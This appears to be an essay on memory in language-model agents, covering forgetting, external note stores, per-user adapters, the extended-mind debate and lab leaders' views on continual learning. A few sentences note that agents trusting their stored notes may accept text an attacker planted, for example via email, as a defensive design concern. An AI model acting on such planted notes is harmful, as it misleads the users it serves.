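As of late 2026, Xu and colleagues still consider reliable, continual updating of frontier models an unsolved problem. They suggest that future models may need different designs or initial training before anyone can update them safely. They recommend retrieval as the default for recent, private and fast-changing information, and a separate training channel for skills an agent must keep without its notes.

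### Forgetting too much and too little

A network trained on new data can lose abilities it had before, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. The drop in HellaSwag accuracy after fine-tuning on invented facts is one example. The training rule optimizes only for fit to the new data and does nothing to protect the weights that older abilities depend on.

Elastic weight consolidation adds such protection as a penalty:

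loss = loss on new data + (λ/2) × Σ Fᵢ × (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Here θᵢ* is the value of weight i before the new training, θᵢ is its current value, and Fᵢ estimates how strongly the old tasks depend on that weight. The penalty for changing a weight with an F of 100 is a hundred times the penalty for the same change to a weight with an F of 1. The constant λ sets the balance between old and new tasks. The model learns little if λ is too high and forgets the old tasks if it is too low. The method also needs two extra numbers for every weight, or 14 billion for a model with 7 billion parameters.

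Rehearsal instead mixes old examples into the new training data. If developers no longer have the original data or cannot train on all of it again, they can use self-synthesized rehearsal, in which the model writes examples that resemble what it learned before. Xu and colleagues note that such methods reduce forgetting but do not eliminate it.

Training can have side effects even when it adds no facts. *MemToC* (2026) tested how well models choose between what they have learned and what a tool returns when the two conflict, using 6,504 test cases built from 542 factual questions. Fine-tuning could improve these choices, but it often made models less robust and worse at declining to answer. Developers who train a model to use its store better therefore need to check its other behaviour too.

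Removing something from the weights is also hard. A training example changes many weights slightly, and those weights affect answers about other things. The only sure way to remove its influence from a shared model is to train again without it, which is impractical each time a user deletes a note. An edit can stop a model from stating a fact, but the fact may still affect other answers.

Giving each user a separate adapter makes deletion easier. If a user closes their account, the company can delete the adapter, and the shared weights never contained the user's data. If the user wants only one fact removed, the company has to train a new adapter without it, or return to a version from before the assistant learned it and repeat the later training. Xu and colleagues therefore recommend that developers keep earlier versions, record where every piece of training data came from, and block an update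 if tests show the model has got worse. Retraining also requires the user's other notes, so the company has to keep them in a store anyway.

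## Does such a store count as memory?

Developers have named their systems MemGPT, Mem0 and LangMem, and in the sense engineers use for computers, the names are accurate. A computer's memory holds data until a program needs it, and so does a database of notes. People who object to the word usually have another sense in mind, because "memory" runs together three questions:

- Persistence: does information from one session last, so that it can affect a later one?
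- Unaided ability: does experience change what the system can do when nobody gives it its notes?
- Likeness to people: does the system store and recall things the way a person does?

A frozen model with a store has persistence, since a note saved on Monday can change a recipe it writes on Friday. Without the store, the model can do nothing it couldn't do before, because its weights haven't changed. It is harder to judge whether this resembles human memory.

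In 2020, Lewis and colleagues called their index of Wikipedia a non-parametric memory, by which they meant something close to persistence. They added it to supplement the memory in the model's weights. Xu and colleagues point out that agent developers have since shifted the emphasis to the external store because it is easier to deploy and control.

Du describes memory as what makes a stateless text generator adaptive, and compares it to a belief state. In the theory of decisions under uncertainty, a belief state is a summary of the past that stands in for the parts of the world an agent can't observe. A good one keeps everything in the history that matters for choosing the next action. A store can contain the whole history and still fail this standard if the search returns the wrong part.

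Psychologists separate episodic memory, for particular events such as last night's dinner, from semantic memory, for general knowledge such as what a noodle is. Researchers who study agents have borrowed the terms but apply them to different things:

| Term | Du | Zhou and colleagues | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working memory | Whatever fits in the context window | The live state of a task, such as open files and partial plans | The context window |
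| Episodic memory | Records of particular events | Records of earlier runs | The external store |
| Semantic memory | General facts, some distilled from those records | General facts and conventions, often in a RAG collection | The weights, from pre-training |
| A fourth kind | Procedural: saved skills and plans | Personalized: facts about a user or team | Experiential: lasting changes from the agent's own experience |

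A note that a user prefers the DD/MM/YYYY date format counts as semantic memory for Du, but as an entry in an episodic store for Xu and colleagues.

### Memos

Xu and colleagues use "memo" for what an agent has learned and stores outside itself. They reserve "internalized memory" for a lasting change in the part of the system that processes new inputs, such as the weights or an adapter. One can tell them apart by withholding the memo and testing what the system can still do.

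Such a store has been compared to a diary. Someone who writes a lesson in a diary can use it only if they open the diary and the situation reminds them of the entry, while someone who has absorbed the lesson can use it anywhere. Reflexion, an agent that writes critiques of its own attempts, can collect thousands of critiques and still run the same model in every session.

Xu and colleagues also cite a 1981 study of physics students. Novices grouped problems by surface features, such as an inclined plane, while experts grouped them by principle, such as conservation of energy. An embedding search could easily group problems as the novices did, because two problems about inclined planes share most of their words. But the language model that reads the results learned physics in training and may recognize the principle anyway. A note could also state the principle. Xu and colleagues accept that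 a frozen model can apply a rule it finds in its notes, and that such a rule can generalize perfectly.

Xu and colleagues therefore make two separate claims. The first, which an experiment could refute, is that under certain conditions a system that only adds notes needs far more experience than one that updates its weights. The second is that adding notes isn't internalized learning, however well the system performs. This follows from their definition, so no experiment could refute it. It is a proposal about how to sort systems and should be judged by whether the sorting is useful.

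Distinguishing between a lesson kept in a store and one trained into the model helps predict failures. If a search misses the lesson, an agent with only a store acts as if it had never learned it, while a model trained on the lesson doesn't depend on the search. But a developer who replaces the model has to train the new one on the lesson again, whereas they can keep the store.

Some cases are hard to classify. An agent might save a program that computes every discount in a shop as a file in its store, then run it on new inputs without the model having to work out the rule again. Xu and colleagues would call the program a memo, because deleting the file removes the ability. Other agents keep the language model frozen but learn from experience which records to retrieve. Xu and colleagues count that learned retrieval rule as internalized, so by their definition something can be internalized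 without being in the language model's weights.

Reading notes might be a form of learning. Researchers have shown that, in simplified models, processing examples in the context has the same effect as a step of gradient descent, the method used to train weights. Xu and colleagues reply that the effect ends when the examples leave the context.

### The comparison with the brain

Xu and colleagues draw on complementary learning systems, a theory James McClelland and colleagues set out in 1995. According to the theory, the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, quickly records individual episodes. The neocortex, the brain's outer layer, slowly learns general patterns from many episodes, partly because the brain replays them during sleep. This division protects old knowledge, because a single network that learned quickly from every new event would overwrite what it already knew, as language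 models can when developers fine-tune them.

A store resembles the hippocampus in that it can save an event after a single exposure, and the weights resemble the neocortex. Most agents have no equivalent of replay, which would transfer lessons from the store into the weights.

The American patient Henry Molaison was left with only one of the two systems intact after a surgeon removed most of his hippocampus on both sides in 1953 to treat his epilepsy. He kept many memories from his youth but could no longer form lasting memories of events. A frozen model without a store similarly has broad knowledge up to a cutoff date and none after it. But Molaison could still learn new motor skills through practice, while a frozen model can't store new skills in its weights.

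The theory gives no grounds for denying that a store is memory. Neuroscientists say the hippocampus holds memories even before the neocortex has learned anything from them. If the comparison is sound, an agent with a store has a fast memory but no way to learn slowly from it. Xu and colleagues come close to saying this when they write that most agents emphasize "the hippocampal half".

Developers use the language of sleep for processes that don't do what sleep does in the theory. In 2025, the MemGPT team proposed "sleep-time compute", in which a model reorganizes its notes between sessions. Xu and colleagues object that this rewrites text without changing the weights, and the same is true of the process OpenAI calls dreaming. Google Research's *The sleep framework* presents a method meant to help language models retain knowledge as they continue to learn.

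### Otto's notebook

Philosophers argued about external memory long before language models existed. The best-known argument is in *The Extended Mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998), which begins with the video game Tetris, where players fit falling shapes into gaps. Turning a shape by pressing a button takes about 300 milliseconds, including the time to choose the button, while imagining the turn takes about 1,000. Players often press the button to find out whether a shape would fit. Clark and Chalmers propose that if a process would count as thinking if it happened entirely in the head, it should also count when part of it happens outside.

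They then extend this to beliefs. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, recalls that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He looks up the address and goes there too. Most people would agree that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street before she thought about it. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto did as well, because the notebook does for him what memory does for her. If his twin had the same brain but had written down 51st Street, the twin would believe something different.

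Clark and Chalmers answer several objections. Someone could steal Otto's notebook, but a surgeon could also tamper with Inga's brain. Otto can't consult the notebook in the shower, but Inga can't use her memory while she is asleep. They add that losing the notebook would reduce Otto's abilities, just as losing part of his brain would. Xu and colleagues start from the same kind of fact, that an agent loses its abilities without its notes, but conclude that the notes were never part of what it had learned. The conclusions differ because Clark and Chalmers ask what the whole system can do, while Xu and colleagues ask what one component has learned.

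Clark and Chalmers don't count every record as part of the mind. They list four features that make Otto's case clear:

1. The notebook is a constant in his life, and he rarely acts without consulting it when it is relevant.
2. Its information is directly available without difficulty.
3. He automatically accepts what he finds in it.
4. He consciously accepted the information at some earlier time, and it is there for that reason.

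### Does a vector store meet the conditions?

A program that searches its store for every request consults it even more regularly than Otto consults his notebook. Agents that decide when to search consult their stores less regularly. A request for a noodle recipe, for example, may not prompt a search of old conversations. Clark and Chalmers think a personal organizer is less clearly part of someone's beliefs if that person often acts without opening it.

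Vector search does worst on the criterion of easy availability. Otto knows what he is looking for, but a similarity search can miss a passage that shares little with the request. It can also return an outdated version of a fact. Clark and Chalmers say that Inga's friend Lucy, who has a slow connection to her memory, still has the belief, but they would hesitate if she had to struggle to recall it and often failed. By that standard, some notes in a store can count as beliefs while others don't. For example, an allergy note wouldn't count if ordinary food requests never retrieved it, because it couldn't guide what the assistant recommends.

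Language models usually accept what they retrieve, though less readily when a figure is far from the truth. People also distrust a recollection that seems absurd, so this exception doesn't seriously weaken the comparison. But an agent that trusts its notes as readily as Otto trusts his will also accept a note that an attacker planted. Labeling notes by source, so that the model treats some with suspicion, makes the agent safer but also less like Otto.

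Many stores fail the condition about earlier acceptance. A background process may write notes that nobody checks, and some of these notes have no support in the conversation. It is also unclear whether a language model can consciously accept anything. Clark and Chalmers doubt that this condition is necessary, since people might acquire beliefs through subliminal perception or tampering. They ask whether Otto would believe something that another person had written into his notebook, and leave the question open. The question matters in practice for an agent that reads email, because without the condition, a sentence planted by a stranger could count as one of the agent's beliefs.

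A short file that the software loads into every prompt meets the conditions best, especially if a person wrote or checked it. A large vector store meets them only for some notes and requests. Even if Clark and Chalmers are right about Otto, their argument doesn't cover every store sold as memory.

### The objections of Adams and Aizawa

Adams and Aizawa (2001), in *The bounds of cognition*, agree that the skull has no special importance and that thinking could in principle extend beyond it. They argue that it doesn't when people use tools, because two requirements aren't met.

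One objection concerns meaning. The marks in Otto's notebook refer to 53rd Street only because people have agreed on what such marks mean, while Inga's recollection doesn't depend on any agreement. Adams and Aizawa call the meaning of the marks derived and hold that cognition must involve meaning that isn't derived.

The other requirement concerns how the process works. Otto has to pick up the notebook, find the page and read it, and Inga does none of this when she remembers. Similar behaviour isn't enough for Adams and Aizawa. A program that stored every sensible conversation in a giant table could pass as human, but it would only be looking up replies.

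In a later paper, *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, Adams and Aizawa accuse their opponents of confusing what is connected to a mind with what is part of it. A nerve that drives a muscle is connected to it but isn't part of it. They illustrate the mistake with a joke in which a pencil thinks that 2 + 2 = 4 because it is connected to a mathematician. In *Cognitive Spread*, Zed Adams (a different Adams) and Maher deny that the main argument for the extended mind makes this mistake. They propose that a mind spreads over a connected system only if the whole system does something meaningful and takes responsibility for it.

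The requirement about meaning doesn't clearly favour weights over a store. Adams and Aizawa hold that even a computer running the exact program of a human brain would lack cognition unless its internal states had meaning of their own. If a language model's states lack such meaning, neither its weights nor its store counts as memory in their sense. If training gives the states such meaning, the sentences in the store still have only derived meaning, and the objection applies to the store alone. The embeddings are harder to classify, because they also come from training and nobody assigned meanings to their values, but the language model that reads the retrieved text never receives them.

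Adams and Aizawa also compare memory in the brain with external records, using a list of properties by the psychologist Merlin Donald. Records in the brain have a fixed medium, limited capacity and a constrained format, and they don't last forever. External records can be permanent, almost unlimited in size and easy to revise. A vector store has most of the external properties, except for retrieval. Donald describes retrieval as constrained in the brain and unconstrained outside it, and a similarity search that returns five passages in response to a cue is quite constrained.

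Psychologists have found that people recall the beginning and end of a list better than the middle. Some older language models showed a similar pattern with passages in a prompt, but large recent models barely show it on simple questions. The pattern therefore seems to depend on the model and its training, so it is weak evidence that people and language models share a kind of memory.

Adams and Aizawa doubt that any science could cover tools as varied as photo albums, address books and strings around fingers. Clark replied that surprising laws can unite very different things, citing mathematical patterns that apply to city sizes, word frequencies and avalanches. Adams and Aizawa answered that the possibility of such a law is not evidence that one exists. Stores for language models are less varied than the tools on their list, since most work by putting text into a context window. Researchers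 have found some regularities in these systems, such as agents' tendency to copy the output of similar stored cases. But these are regularities of a few designs, and they don't show that the systems are the same kind of thing as human memory.

### The store as part of the design

Zhou and colleagues draw on Clark and Chalmers but decline to endorse the latter's stronger claims about what a mind is. They treat the boundary between an agent and its environment as a design choice that affects performance. They rely mainly on the cognitive scientist Donald Norman, who described objects such as lists and maps as cognitive artefacts. A map, for example, shows spatial relations that a traveller would otherwise have to work out.

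On this view, a store belongs to the agent's system because it changes the problem the model has to solve. A coding agent with notes on a project can apply the project's conventions without first having to discover them. The store's value depends much more on whether it makes the relevant history clear when the model has to decide something than on how much it saves. Zhou and colleagues describe common failures in the same terms. Outdated notes misrepresent the present, overly general summaries lose needed detail, raw logs bury it, and planted text introduces false premises.

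This account is practical, and it fits the evidence that accuracy depends heavily on how a program presents its notes, such as whether it includes their dates. But the account doesn't distinguish memory from other aids. A calculator also changes the problem a model has to solve, but using one doesn't mean the model remembers the answer.

### Is a store a workaround?

People who call a store a workaround may mean that it is inferior, temporary, or both. A company whose staff had perfect recall would still keep minutes, because other people need to check what the staff agreed.

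For separate facts, a store is at least as good as fine-tuning, which often fails to teach them in a form the model can use. It may be worse for skills that are hard to put into words or code. Some of its advantages don't depend on the weaknesses of today's models. A person can inspect a note, trace it to a source, limit it to one user or delete it. Even critics such as Xu and colleagues write that retrieval was "the right choice to ship" and want developers to keep it, alongside a separate channel for lasting lessons.

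Some techniques have turned out to be temporary. MemGPT's method of moving messages out of a small context window matters less now that windows are large, and Mem0 has dropped its updating and deleting steps. But in both cases developers continued to keep records outside the model.

### Is learning during use the missing piece?

Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, is among the laboratory leaders who consider continual learning unsolved. He said in January that it "has not been cracked yet" (Kantrowitz, 2026, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI’s Next Breakthroughs*). He also wanted better memory and more efficient use of the context window.

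In a 2026 conversation with Garry Tan of the start-up investor Y Combinator, Hassabis listed continual learning, long-term reasoning and memory among the open problems, according to OKKY's *딥마인드 Demis Hassabis가 말하는 Agent, Memory, 과학의 미래*, a Korean transcript. He gave roughly even odds that solving them would take one or two big new ideas rather than improvements to existing methods. Tan described current agents as using a stopgap, in which software organizes memories and feeds them back to an unchanged model, and Hassabis agreed. Hassabis did his doctoral research on how the hippocampus integrates new knowledge with old. Penfield, in *The Man Who Studied the Hippocampus Is Telling You What's Missing*, quotes him as calling the present approach "duct tape". He was referring to putting everything into the context window, so the remark criticizes long contexts at least as much as databases.

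Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, objects to a separate training phase. "All learning is continual," he says in Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. He and Javed have founded Oak Lab to build agents that keep learning from their own experience. They argue that the world is far more complex than any agent, so an agent's approximations always need updating. But a store can be updated every minute, so to show that the weights must change, they would also need to show that an agent must change how it interprets what it reads. Sutton considers catastrophic forgetting "totally curable", but reliably updating frontier models remains unsolved.

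Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, thinks learning during use may be unnecessary for most purposes. In a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that pre-training and learning from the context might be enough to reach what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center". He said learning from context is weaker and more short-term than human learning on the job, but that a million tokens can hold days of human learning. He also said Anthropic was working on continual learning and had a good chance of solving it within a year or two.

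He thought one way to do that was to lengthen the context, which he called an engineering problem. Patel replied that windows had grown from about 2,000 tokens to 128,000 between 2020 and 2023 but had stayed in roughly the same range since, and that users reported worse results with very long inputs. Amodei suggested that this can happen when developers train a model on shorter contexts than they offer to customers. The engineering problem is large, since a context of 10 million tokens would take up 2.6 terabytes at the 256 kibibytes per token that Qwen3-32B needs for its key-value cache.

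All of these people have a commercial interest in the answer. Anthropic sells frozen models with long contexts, Oak Lab is trying to replace such models, and Penfield's post promotes a memory product. Their statements are forecasts and judgments. The more informative part of the interview with Amodei is a disagreement about a particular job.

Patel employs video editors who spend months learning the audience's preferences and Patel's taste. Patel said a language model might do a seven-out-of-ten job of picking the best clips from a transcript, but there was no way to help it improve as an employee would. Amodei answered that coding agents had become very productive without learning on the job. Patel thought code was a special case, because the codebase is already an external memory. Amodei drew the opposite conclusion, because a model could read in one session what a new employee might need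 six months to learn.

Amodei expected an AI editor to work in the same way, by studying past interviews, audience reactions and the history of edits, and by asking questions. The history would contain many examples of Patel's taste even if nobody had written down a rule. Whether this is enough depends on how much a frozen model can infer from such examples. The theorem by Xu and colleagues also depends on an assumption about this ability.
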